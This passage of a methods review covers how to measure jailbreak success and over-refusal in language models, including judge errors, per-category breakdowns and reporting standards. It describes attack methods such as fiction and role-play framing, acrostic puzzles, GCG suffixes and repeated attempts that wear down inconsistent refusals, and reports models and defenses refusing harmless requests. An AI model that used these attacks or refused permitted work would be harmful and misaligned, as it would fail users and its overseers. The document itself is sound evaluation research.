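That is below the cell's entire Wilson interval of 30% to 70%. Chance can't explain the result, since a cell with a true rate of 5% would produce ten or more refusals less than once in ten million tests. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve, which doesn't fit one broken cell among 99 good ones. With 200 prompts in every cell and the same rates, the estimate would be about 45%.

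Structured regression has a similar weakness. If a model refuses only Thai questions about medication, only the indicator for that exact combination can represent the failure. If the other coefficients stay fixed, the penalty reduces that indicator's coefficient by an amount inversely proportional to the number of prompts in the cell, and sets it to zero if it is small enough. Cross-validation chooses the penalty that works best across all the cells, which may be too strong for this one. In the speech data, the method moved the estimates for the groups with the highest and lowest error rates toward the average.

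Bayesian models can also hide failures if their starting assumptions are too confident. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that can pool results across domains, subdomains and individual questions, and recommends it even for fewer than 20 results per test. One example starts from the assumption that domains differ very little. If the average refusal rate were 5%, that assumption would put most cells between about 4% and 6%. The assumption did little harm in the example, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, because each domain had more than 1,000 questions. With 15 prompts per cell, the same assumption could hide almost any failure.

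Luettgau and colleagues also treat two results as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. This is risky for small cells. If a cell has no refusals in 15 prompts, its interval is 0% to 20%, which contains the 1,500-prompt test's interval of 4.0% to 6.2%. The two results would count as equivalent, even though the cell's true rate could be three times the overall rate.

Good evidence supports using hierarchical models, which estimate all levels of the data together. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignore the structure of the data can produce false differences between models. In its test of AI agents, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. But *Agent Evaluation Reliability*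 (2026) warns that a hierarchical model can produce an estimate even where the data provide no basis for a comparison. For example, a refusal rate for a cell with no prompts would come entirely from the other cells and the model's assumptions.

Testers should therefore publish the number of refusals and prompts in each cell next to any pooled estimate. They should use both observed and pooled rates to choose which cells to sample again, so that pooling doesn't keep a cell with a real problem from being checked.

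## Are responses scored equally well in every category?

If a judge often scores a murder scene in a story as harmful, fiction will look like a weak spot even when the model handles it well.

### How judges work

Testers use keyword rules, classifiers, model judges and people to score responses. A keyword rule searches a response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". A classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A model judge is a general language model given written scoring instructions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models. Classifiers appeared in 39 of them, model judges in 35, keyword rules in 14 and human judges in 13, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

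Keyword rules depend on how a model phrases its refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the start of each response with standard refusals and counts a match as an over-refusal, even if the response goes on to answer the question. Rules can also go out of date. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. A rule that looked only for apologies would miss nearly all of the newer models' refusals.

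Model judges' scores depend on how their prompts are worded. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge 12 versions of its prompt and had it score six models' responses to the same 400 harmful requests. Changing only the wording moved the overall measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. The effect ranged from zero for harassment to 39.6 points for copyright.

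The style of a response can also affect its score. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologies and the order of the answers sway model judges, and that even the best panel of judges only reduced the problem. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four safety judges on bullet points, news and storytelling, and found that style can change how often a judge misses harmful content. A judge checked only on direct answers may therefore do worse on stories.

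### What does a success rate estimate?

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack tests to medical trials. If 65% of patients in a trial survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, those rates describe only the patients in the trial. Concluding that the new treatment is better for patients in general requires knowing whom the trial represents and what counts as better.

An attack test estimates the true success rate, a, which is the probability that the attacker reaches a goal drawn from the goal distribution. This distribution is the range of harmful requests that the test represents and how common each one is. The rate also depends on the success criteria, which define what counts as a harmful response, and on the conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and number of attempts. The test prompts approximate the distribution and the judge approximates the criteria,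 so either can introduce errors.

Two measured rates can be fairly compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them well. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail the first requirement, no matter how many patients it had.

Attack success rates for different topics are often not comparable, because testers rarely make sure that the prompts are equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues say this can be like giving a novice test on adult content and a graduate-level one on hate speech. A higher success rate in one topic may only mean that its prompts were easier for the attacker. The comparison is more meaningful if the prompts for both topics are a fair sample of real use, because the rates then describe how often the system fails on each topic in practice.

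### One attempt or many?

A success rate over many attempts measures something different from a success rate for one attempt, because an attacker can get past inconsistent refusals by asking again. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 100 harmful prompts, with 49 responses per prompt at each of many sampling settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with randomness, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Repeated attempts therefore explain much of the effect that was credited to the settings themselves when this attack was introduced.

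Repeating a plain request is a strong baseline for any attack that gets many attempts. Fifty plain attempts reached 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat, close to the 88% that an earlier study reported for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, although the two studies used different judges. Most of the other methods scored below 60%.

### When "harmful" prompts are harmless

The 160 prompts in that earlier study cover 16 categories of prohibited use, with ten in each. Models answered 31% to 52% of them without any attack, and over 80% in some categories. One supposedly harmful prompt about adult content is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't prohibit under any reasonable reading.

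Most of the ten political prompts were borderline because they begin with "Can you" and never specify a campaign. For example, a model can answer that it is able to write campaign emails without writing any. Some prompts don't mention politics, so the model could reasonably take "campaign" to mean marketing. The only clear violation was a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Llama 3 refused to answer.

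Including allowed requests among prompts that a model is expected to refuse inflates the measured failure rate. If two of ten prompts are plainly allowed, a model that follows the policy perfectly and answers both will appear to have a 20% failure rate. The size of this error varies by category, so a tester could mistake badly chosen prompts for a weakness in the model.

### Equal accuracy, different rates

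Even with good prompts, the judge's errors affect the result. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge marks as harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmful. With one attempt per goal, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B.

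These figures are enough to work out the judge's error rates. When half of the responses are harmful, accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, so an accuracy of 0.80 means TPR − FPR = 0.60. The measured rate is (TPR + FPR) / 2, so TPR + FPR = 0.92 for A and 1.20 for B.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
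| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Measured success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more of A's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones, so B looks less safe although the two systems are equally vulnerable.

Real judges also have similar accuracy but make different errors. Yang and colleagues ran seven judges on about 35,000 responses to disguised Chinese queries. 20% of the responses were unsafe according to the study's reference labels, which stronger models produced and experts partly checked. The last column shows the rate each judge would report, calculated with the formula.

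| Judge | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 82.1% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 82.1% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 82.7% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed cases counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 83.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed cases counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 80.1% | 24% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% | 64% |

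WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard are almost equally accurate, but one would give a rate three times as high as the other's. YuFeng-XGuard comes close to the true rate only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. They wouldn't in a category with a very different true rate.

Most of these judges would report too low a rate, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked judges against more than 6,000 human-checked labels, found that judges significantly overestimate attack success. So a tester can't assume that judge errors always bias the rate in the same direction.

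The judges' errors also depend on the attack. For the acrostic puzzles, which hide an answer in the first characters of separate pieces of text, 91% of responses were unsafe. The seven judges flagged between 1% and 26% of those unsafe responses, so none would report a rate above 33%. For three role-play templates, only 10% to 13% of responses were unsafe, but PolyGuard would report at least 85%. A tester who relied on PolyGuard would conclude that role play was the bigger problem.

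A defense can change the judge's errors by changing what the model writes. Suppose that fiction attacks truly succeed 10% of the time, and that the judge flags 90% of harmful stories and 30% of harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 36%. If a defense makes the model refuse all fiction requests and the judge never flags a refusal, the measured rate falls to zero. That is a drop of 36 points, but the true success rate has fallen by only 10.

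### Correcting for the judge's errors

Solving the formula for a gives an estimate of the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system B. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The tester first has to estimate the judge's error rates by having people label some of the responses, which adds uncertainty. If people label 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from system B, this step alone gives the corrected rate a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, even with unlimited test prompts.

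The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by the difference between them. If they are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate. Chance can also push the measured rate below the FPR, which makes the estimate negative.

Using error rates from the wrong category can make the correction useless. Suppose a judge flags 26% of unsafe acrostic responses and 12% of safe ones, and therefore flags 25% of all acrostic responses. Correcting that figure with YuFeng-XGuard's overall error rates would still give 25%, although the true unsafe rate is 91%.

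The formula also doesn't apply directly when the attacker gets many attempts, because each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 39% of the time. A completely safe model would then appear to have a 39% attack success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations:

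1. Define what the test measures, for example by specifying the goal distribution, success criteria and conditions.
2. Compare only rates that estimate comparable quantities and would support the claim in question.
3. Check that complying with each harmful prompt would really meet the success criteria.
4. Report the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, and correct for any large differences.

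The evidence from Yang and colleagues and from Zhang suggests that the fourth recommendation should also cover topics, since judges' errors and their sensitivity to wording vary by topic.

### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues tested eight judges on 1,040 responses to GCG, an attack that adds a machine-generated string to a harmful request. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B each produced 520 of the responses. One of the researchers labeled every response by hand and counted 48 successful attacks (4.6%).

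The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the responses and unanimously accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes. Agreement on obvious refusals can therefore make judges look more reliable than they are at identifying successes. These are the errors four of the judges made, compared with the human labels.

| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
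|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

Human labels gave the two models similar success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation. A tester could therefore have called either model safer by choosing a different judge, although only the OpenAI Moderation difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

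The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 successful attacks against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3. Most of the ones it missed in the second group were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news, so its weakness on this topic lowered its detection rate for Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation. It also raised 34 false alarms on Llama 3, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It reads the response without the request, and it flagged responses for the word "bomb" even when the model was refusing to help.

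Automated judges also disagreed about fiction. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and a model judge with explicit criteria treated it as a parody.

Some judges give a score instead of a verdict, so the tester has to choose a cutoff. For one judge with a scale from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. *UpSafe°C* (Sun et al., 2025) uses the stricter cutoff, so a response that scores 4 out of 5 counts as safe. The cutoff hardly mattered for another judge with a scale from 0 to 10, because most of its scores were near 0 or 10.

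The human labels are also fallible. They come from one person, who required only compliance for requests about weapons or hacking but required a plausible harmful effect for fake news. Someone using different criteria would have gotten different counts. Human judges can also be less accurate on some topics than on others. The researchers note that a programmer can tell whether code would work but may not recognize a false claim about an unfamiliar country.

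Large differences depend less on the choice of judge. Editing the models to remove refusals worked far better than GCG according to all eight judges' scores, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

### More than refused or answered

Even a perfect judge loses information if it can only record "refused" or "answered". Cui and colleagues, who created OR-Bench, call refusal "a false binary" because a model can help without either refusing or giving the harmful answer.

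Li and colleagues developed a finer taxonomy and applied it to 16 models' responses to 200 harmful requests. A response fully complies if it delivers what the user asked for, partially complies if it delivers a recognizable part, and doesn't comply if it delivers none. A response that announces a refusal and then gives the answer still counts as compliance, because the taxonomy classifies responses by their content. Of the responses, 17% fully complied, 4% partially complied and 77% didn't comply. A filter blocked most of the rest.

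The taxonomy also describes how models refuse. In 39% of refusals, the model gave useful information or support instead of what the user asked for. This was least common for violent and sexual harms, so the help that a single "refused" label doesn't show is more common in other topics.

A safe completion is a response that helps as much as it safely can. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured safe completion on harmless health prompts that resemble harmful ones. A keyword rule counted refusals, and a model judge, Grok-4, rated each response as no value, safety education, a partial answer or a full answer. The safe completion rate is the share of responses rated as partial or full answers.

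On about 1,000 of the hardest prompts, the medical model Meditron-7B refused only 6.9%, but its safe completion rate was below 10%, so over 80% of its responses were neither refusals nor useful answers. On refusal rate alone, it would have ranked among the best of the 30 models. Qwen-Max also refused few prompts (0.1%), but its safe completion rate was about 70%.

The two measures can also overlap. The keyword rule counted 66.8% of GPT-5's responses as refusals, yet the researchers describe its safe completion rate as high. If that rate was above 33.2%, some responses must have counted as both refusals and useful answers.

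The benchmark may also include prompts that are not harmless. One asks how to reinterpret the colors in images of skin to support an "illusory" story. It appears to ask for fabricated medical evidence, so the fifteen models that refused it may have been right to do so.

### A finer scale

Together, these definitions can form a scale for how much help a response gives. In the examples, a novelist asks for a scene in which a burglar picks a lock.

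| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | A refusal, a block by a filter or an irrelevant reply | "I can't help with that." |
| 1: redirection | Only warnings, referrals or an offer to do something else | An offer to write a different scene |
| 2: substitute | Useful content, but not what the user asked for | Advice on building suspense |
| 3: partial | Part of what the user asked for, with something important missing | A scene that ends before the burglar reaches the lock |
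| 4: full | Everything the user asked for, with or without a warning | The complete scene |

Harm needs a separate score because a model can refuse and still do harm in the same response. A simple scale gives 0 to a response with nothing the policy prohibits, 1 to prohibited content with little practical use, and 2 to prohibited content that would help someone do harm. If the policy allows violent fiction, a murder scene that teaches the reader nothing dangerous would score 4 for help and 0 for harm.

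The usual rates can be calculated from these scores. On harmless requests, levels 0 to 2 count as full over-refusal and level 3 counts as partial over-refusal, which would include Korean answers that leave out important steps included in the English answers. On harmful requests, a harm score of 2 counts as a successful attack, and a harm score of 0 with help at level 2 or 3 counts as a safe completion. If the tester publishes the number of responses at each level, readers can apply a different cutoff.

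Finer distinctions are harder to judge. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels 95% of the time on whether a response complied fully, partially or not at all, but only 83% of the time on whether a refusal included a useful substitute. Testers should therefore check the boundary between levels 1 and 2 especially carefully.

A checklist may work better than a scale for requests where leaving something out can be dangerous. *IatroBench* (2026) has 60 medical scenarios written by a physician, who listed six to eight critical actions for each in advance. A judge can then check which of these actions a response covers. In one scenario, a refusal would leave a patient at risk of withdrawal seizures, and the label "refused" wouldn't show that risk.

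## What should a trustworthy robustness report contain?

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 allows testers to report results by category but seldom calls for it. Researchers have proposed stricter standards, but even these need a few additions before readers could reliably detect a defense that refuses all fiction.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST published two relevant drafts in 2026. The first, AI 800-2, covers automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls the practices preliminary and asks for comments by March 31. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises testers to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and to qualify their claims. It also lists publishing transcripts and measuring worst-case behavior as emerging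 practices. Readers can use item-level results to calculate the rate for any category if the tester has labeled each prompt with its topic and form.

In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organizations asked NIST to go further than its draft and consider "disaggregated performance reporting by protected class" for systems used in areas such as housing and health care. Protected classes are groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex or disability, so this reporting wouldn't include a breakdown by topic or form of request.

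The second draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), concerns public documents such as model cards. Its template has a field for "aggregate and disaggregated performance metrics", but filling it in is optional, as is giving confidence intervals. Evaluation results as a whole are only recommended, so a developer could leave them out and still conform. The template also covers the model without the filters around it, because NIST considers documenting whole systems a less mature practice. A card for Claude Fable 5 could have followed the template without mentioning the filter that blocked almost all biology.

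Refusal tests are outside the scope of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union. Some of its general advice still applies, such as measuring the components of a concept separately and checking automated scores against human judgments. According to the guidance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results hold in real conditions. An over-refusal rate of 4% that rises to 41% on a writing service has little external validity, so this requirement is arguably a reason to report breakdowns.

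Recent papers come closer to what refusal tests need. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) offers a report template for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, with a threat model, 95% confidence intervals, results by type of scenario and level of risk, and a check of how often the judge agrees with people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that testers should always evaluate safety and over-refusal together, and notes that work on defenses rarely does this thoroughly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates and only 34% stated which risks they left out.

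### A proposed report

The middle column of this table lists published recommendations. The last column lists additions inferred from the evidence on refusals by category.

| Item | Published recommendation | Inferred addition |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and threat model | Chouldechova and colleagues: define success, the range of goals and the conditions of the attack | The date of the policy, and any harmless requests the developer blocks on purpose |
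| Categories | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: define in advance what the test measures | A dated list of topics, forms, languages and attack families |
| Prompts | *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*: test safety and over-refusal together | Matched harmful and harmless prompts in every cell |
| Baseline | Chouldechova and colleagues: compare only comparable rates | The same prompts with and without the defense |
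| Uncertainty | *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*: give 95% confidence intervals | Counts for every cell, with paraphrases grouped |
| Summary rates | Yu and colleagues: weight results by how common each kind of request is | Pooled, traffic-weighted and worst-cell rates side by side |
| Strictness | *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*: plot risk against usefulness | Comparisons at equal over-refusal, by topic |
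| Judge | Chouldechova and colleagues: report errors by system and attack method | Errors by topic and request form as well |
| Held-out tests | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: keep test questions private to reduce contamination | At least one attack family and one request form that the developers did not use |
| Deployed system | Barocas and colleagues, citing NIST on face recognition: report results for every component | Results for the model alone, with its filters, and with any fallback |

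The policy comes first because readers need it to tell mistaken refusals from deliberate ones. If Anthropic had listed biology as a deliberate block when it launched Fable 5, nobody would have had to guess why the model refused science questions. The threat model is just as important, and it is hard to reconstruct later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define attack success ambiguously. They had to run new experiments for their case study because the logged data from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyze. Testers should therefore save every response and the settings that produced it.

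Fixing the categories in advance stops a tester from choosing the grouping that makes the results look best. Each prompt needs a label for form as well as topic. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which prompts under the single label "violent wrongdoing" split into distinct clusters, including practical planning and role-play stories.

Reports need both the over-refusal rate and the rate of compliance with harmful requests, because one does not reliably predict the other. In OR-Bench, the models that refused more toxic prompts usually refused more harmless ones too. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two rates across 21 models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

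A report should also include results for the same model without the defense. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* found that over-refusal under the same defense, such as Self-Reminder, varied greatly from one model to another. A developer who adopts a defense because it caused few refusals on someone else's model may get a very different result.

The summary rates measure different things. Yu and colleagues' results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, show how much weighting can matter. They multiply the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

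| Category | Harmful prompts refused | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column follows the paper's formula, although the paper prints different products for violence and sexual content. The model refused a larger share of the sexual prompts than of the violent ones, but with this traffic it would fail to refuse about six times as many sexual requests as violent ones. The weighted rate helps estimate what ordinary users will see, but it counts an answer about self-harm as no more serious than one about sex. It is also a poor measure of robustness to a determined attacker, so the report needs the worst-cell rate next to it.

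The judge can also create differences between cells. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses and found biases of up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models. Testers who save the original responses can score them all again with a new judge. This also helps if the company behind the judge model withdraws it, a risk NFHA identified when it tested models for racial bias in housing recommendations.

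A report should include results for both harmful and harmless requests in a form held out from training. Suppose developers train a defense on short stories and the tester holds out screenplays. If the defense lets harmful screenplays through, it hasn't learned to recognize harm in fiction generally. If it refuses harmless screenplays, the over-refusal rate measured on stories was too optimistic.

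The report should lead with results for the whole product, because that is what users deal with. Results for the model alone help explain these by showing how much protection would remain if a filter failed. If the product has a fallback, the report should give the share of harmless requests the fallback handles in each cell and count any harmful answers it gives as successful attacks.

### Comparing defenses at equal strictness

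A safety filter usually scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful and blocks requests that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. A threshold curve plots the share of attacks stopped against the over-refusal rate as the threshold moves, so it covers every setting of the filter, while a single pair of rates covers only one.

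In an invented example, the developer of filter A advertises that it stops 80% of attacks, while the developer of filter B claims only 70%. Each figure is one point on that filter's curve.

| Over-refusal | Attacks stopped by A | Attacks stopped by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 62% |
| 2% | 50% | 70% |
| 5% | 67% | 79% |
| 10% | 80% | 86% |

A's developer chose the setting with 10% over-refusal, and B's chose the one with 2%. B stops more attacks than A at every level of over-refusal. If the curves crossed, the better filter would depend on how much over-refusal a service could accept.

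Some filters have hardly any curve to plot. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Moving the threshold made little difference because 99.8% of the filter's scores were at zero or one. When it was allowed to flag only 1% of harmless content, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. This loss matters to services that can't tolerate many false alarms, but they can't see it from accuracy at the default setting.

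Safety training and system prompts have no adjustable threshold, but a tester can still compare such defenses fairly by calculating how one would perform if the service applied it to a random share of requests. Suppose a model stops 40% of attacks with 2% over-refusal, and a defense raises these figures to 90% and 12%. Applying the defense to 30% of requests would stop 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% = 55% of attacks, with 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5% over-refusal. Another defense with 5% over-refusal is therefore an improvement only if it stops more than 55% of attacks. This method works for comparing defenses against single attempts, but it would be a poor way to run a service, because an attacker could keep trying until a request went through undefended.

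A report that compares filters at equal over-refusal should also say which harmless requests the tester used, because two filters that look equally strict on general conversation could differ greatly on fiction. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested filters on instructions to robots. The researchers first set the thresholds with harmless chat prompts, which may not suit robots, so they set them again with 71 harmless robot instructions. When the filters were strict enough to flag seven of the 71 (10%), harmful tasks in one part of the test still got past the filter and were completed 13% to 62% of the time, depending on the filter. At the same setting, the filters flagged up to 13 of the study's 51 harmless control instructions (25%).

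The same threshold can also be strict in one category and lax in another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a score that predicts an outcome occurring in 50% of people in group A and 30% of people in group B.

| | Threshold | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 26.7% | 28.2% |
| Group B | 0.50 | 9.3% | 52.6% |
| Group B, own threshold | 0.30 | 26.9% | 26.6% |

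The score is equally well calibrated for both groups, so a score of 0.50 means the same probability in each. The gap comes from the difference in how common the outcome is. An identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 makes the connection exact:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

where p is how common the outcome is in the group and PPV is the share of flagged cases that are correct. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.43 for group B. If both groups had the same PPV and the same rate of missed cases, group A would therefore have 2.3 times as many false alarms.

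Suppose A and B are topics, and a filter uses the same threshold for both. It would refuse almost three times as large a share of harmless requests about A as about B, and miss more than half of the harmful requests about B. Giving B its own threshold would even out these rates, but it would triple the number of harmless requests about B that the filter refuses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request could do, so a report should give the threshold for each topic and the reason for it.

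Separate thresholds for request forms are riskier, because attackers can switch to whichever form the filter treats most leniently.

Curves for each category can also help explain a weak result. The filters that Kang and colleagues tested generally avoided false alarms but missed harmful content as a result. Their low average score for identity misrepresentation could mean that they can't recognize it, or only that their thresholds are too high for it. Fixing the first problem probably requires new training data, while changing a threshold is easy.

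### The report for the fiction defense

The report for the invented defense that refuses all fiction would look like this, using the matched harmless prompts. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals.

| | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Allows stories about crime, prohibits instructions that would work | Same |
| Threat model | One attempt per goal, in one form | Same |
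| Categories, fixed before testing | Fiction and other forms | Same |
| Attack success, fiction | 180 of 300, 60% (54–65%) | 0 of 300, 0% (0–1.3%) |
| Attack success, other forms | 40 of 200, 20% (15–26%) | 40 of 200, 20% (15–26%) |
| Over-refusal, fiction | 0 of 300, 0% (0–1.3%) | 300 of 300, 100% (98.7–100%) |
| Over-refusal, other forms | 2 of 200, 1% (0.3–3.6%) | 2 of 200, 1% (0.3–3.6%) |
| Attack success, pooled | 44% | 8% |
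| Attack success, worst cell | 60% (fiction) | 20% (other forms) |
| Over-refusal, pooled | 0.4% | 60.4% |
| Over-refusal, writing service | 0.6% | 41% |
| Over-refusal, bank | About 1% | About 1% |
| Over-refusal, worst cell | 1% (other forms) | 100% (fiction) |
| Judge's errors by category | Not measured | Not measured |
| Held-out attack family and form | Not tested | Not tested |
| Filters and fallbacks | None | None |

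The table supports a narrow claim: "With one attempt per goal, the defense blocked all 300 attacks framed as fiction and also refused all 300 harmless requests for fiction. It made no measurable difference to other attacks, about a fifth of which succeeded." A bank could reasonably use the defense on that basis.

The developer couldn't claim that the defense makes the model "robust to jailbreaks", because one in five attacks that don't use fiction still works. The developer also couldn't claim that the defense recognizes harmful stories, since it treated harmful and harmless ones identically. Even "blocks all attacks that use fiction" would go too far, because nobody has tested the defense on a held-out form, such as a screenplay or a poem, and it may fail to recognize one as fiction.

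The table doesn't include the judge's error rates, so a reader can't tell how many of the 180 successes were harmless stories that the judge scored as harmful. The defense's real benefit could be smaller than it looks.

### A minimum version

A small research team could produce a shorter report with about 700 prompts.

1. State the policy and the number of attempts an attacker gets.
2. Choose five topics and three request forms before running any tests. One form should be direct questions, and the others should be forms that attackers often use, such as fiction and role play.
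3. Collect 20 harmful prompts and 20 matched harmless ones for each of the 15 cells, which makes 300 of each kind. WildJailbreak is a possible source of harmless prompts in jailbreak form.
4. Send all 600 prompts with and without the defense.
5. Add 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts in a form that nobody used while developing the defense, with the harmful ones using an attack family that is also new to it.
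6. Have a person label 200 responses, spread across the forms, to check the judge. At two minutes each, this takes less than seven hours.
7. Publish the counts for every cell, along with the labeled responses if they are safe to share.

Each form has 100 harmless prompts, which is more than enough to distinguish a 2% refusal rate from a 20% one. Each cell has 20, which is enough to detect only near-total failures. If a model refuses all 20, the interval for its true refusal rate is 84% to 100%, but if it refuses none, the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

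The team can leave out traffic weights, because readers who know their own traffic can weight the published cells themselves. It can also skip the threshold curve if the defense has no threshold. It should keep the harmless prompts written in the same forms as the attacks. A clean result would support the claim that the team found no large failure in three forms and five topics.

### Would a breakdown help attackers?

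The most serious objection to a detailed report is that it shows attackers where to look. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation can help people misuse a model. How much it helps depends on how hard the weak cell is to find otherwise. In the earlier example, where an attacker is banned after three attempts, naming the weak attack family would raise the chance of success from 18% to 60%, so a detailed report poses a real risk for a service that limits attempts well.

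Publishing results for each combination of attack and request adds much less risk when anyone can download the model, since attackers can search their own copy for weaknesses anyway. The developer can't fix copies that people already have, so it should find and repair weaknesses before release.

The objection also applies mainly to the attack results. Learning that a model refuses harmless fiction or biology requests gives an attacker little help, so developers can publish over-refusal by category immediately and in full. For attacks, they can start with coarser results. From "The most effective attack family succeeded for 60% of goals", customers learn about the weakness without attackers learning the method. The developer can name the method after fixing the problem or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. Without a deadline, a developer could withhold the name indefinitely by never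 fixing the problem.

Publication can also lead developers to fix weaknesses, so that attackers can no longer exploit them. Barocas and colleagues cite follow-up research showing that *Gender Shades* led the companies it tested to address the gaps it found. There is no comparable study yet of whether publishing refusal rates has the same effect.

### Could developers game the categories?

Any set of categories is partly arbitrary, and a developer can choose one that hides a problem, for example by sorting the prompts for the fiction defense only by topic. Fixing the categories before testing doesn't prevent this, because a developer who already knows about the weakness can choose categories that hide it.

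Item-level results are a better safeguard because outsiders can regroup the prompts and look for patterns. Regrouping won't reveal a pattern if the test contains too few prompts of the relevant kind, so someone other than the developer should choose some of the categories. For example, an outside auditor could add a request form, a topic and a language to the developer's list.

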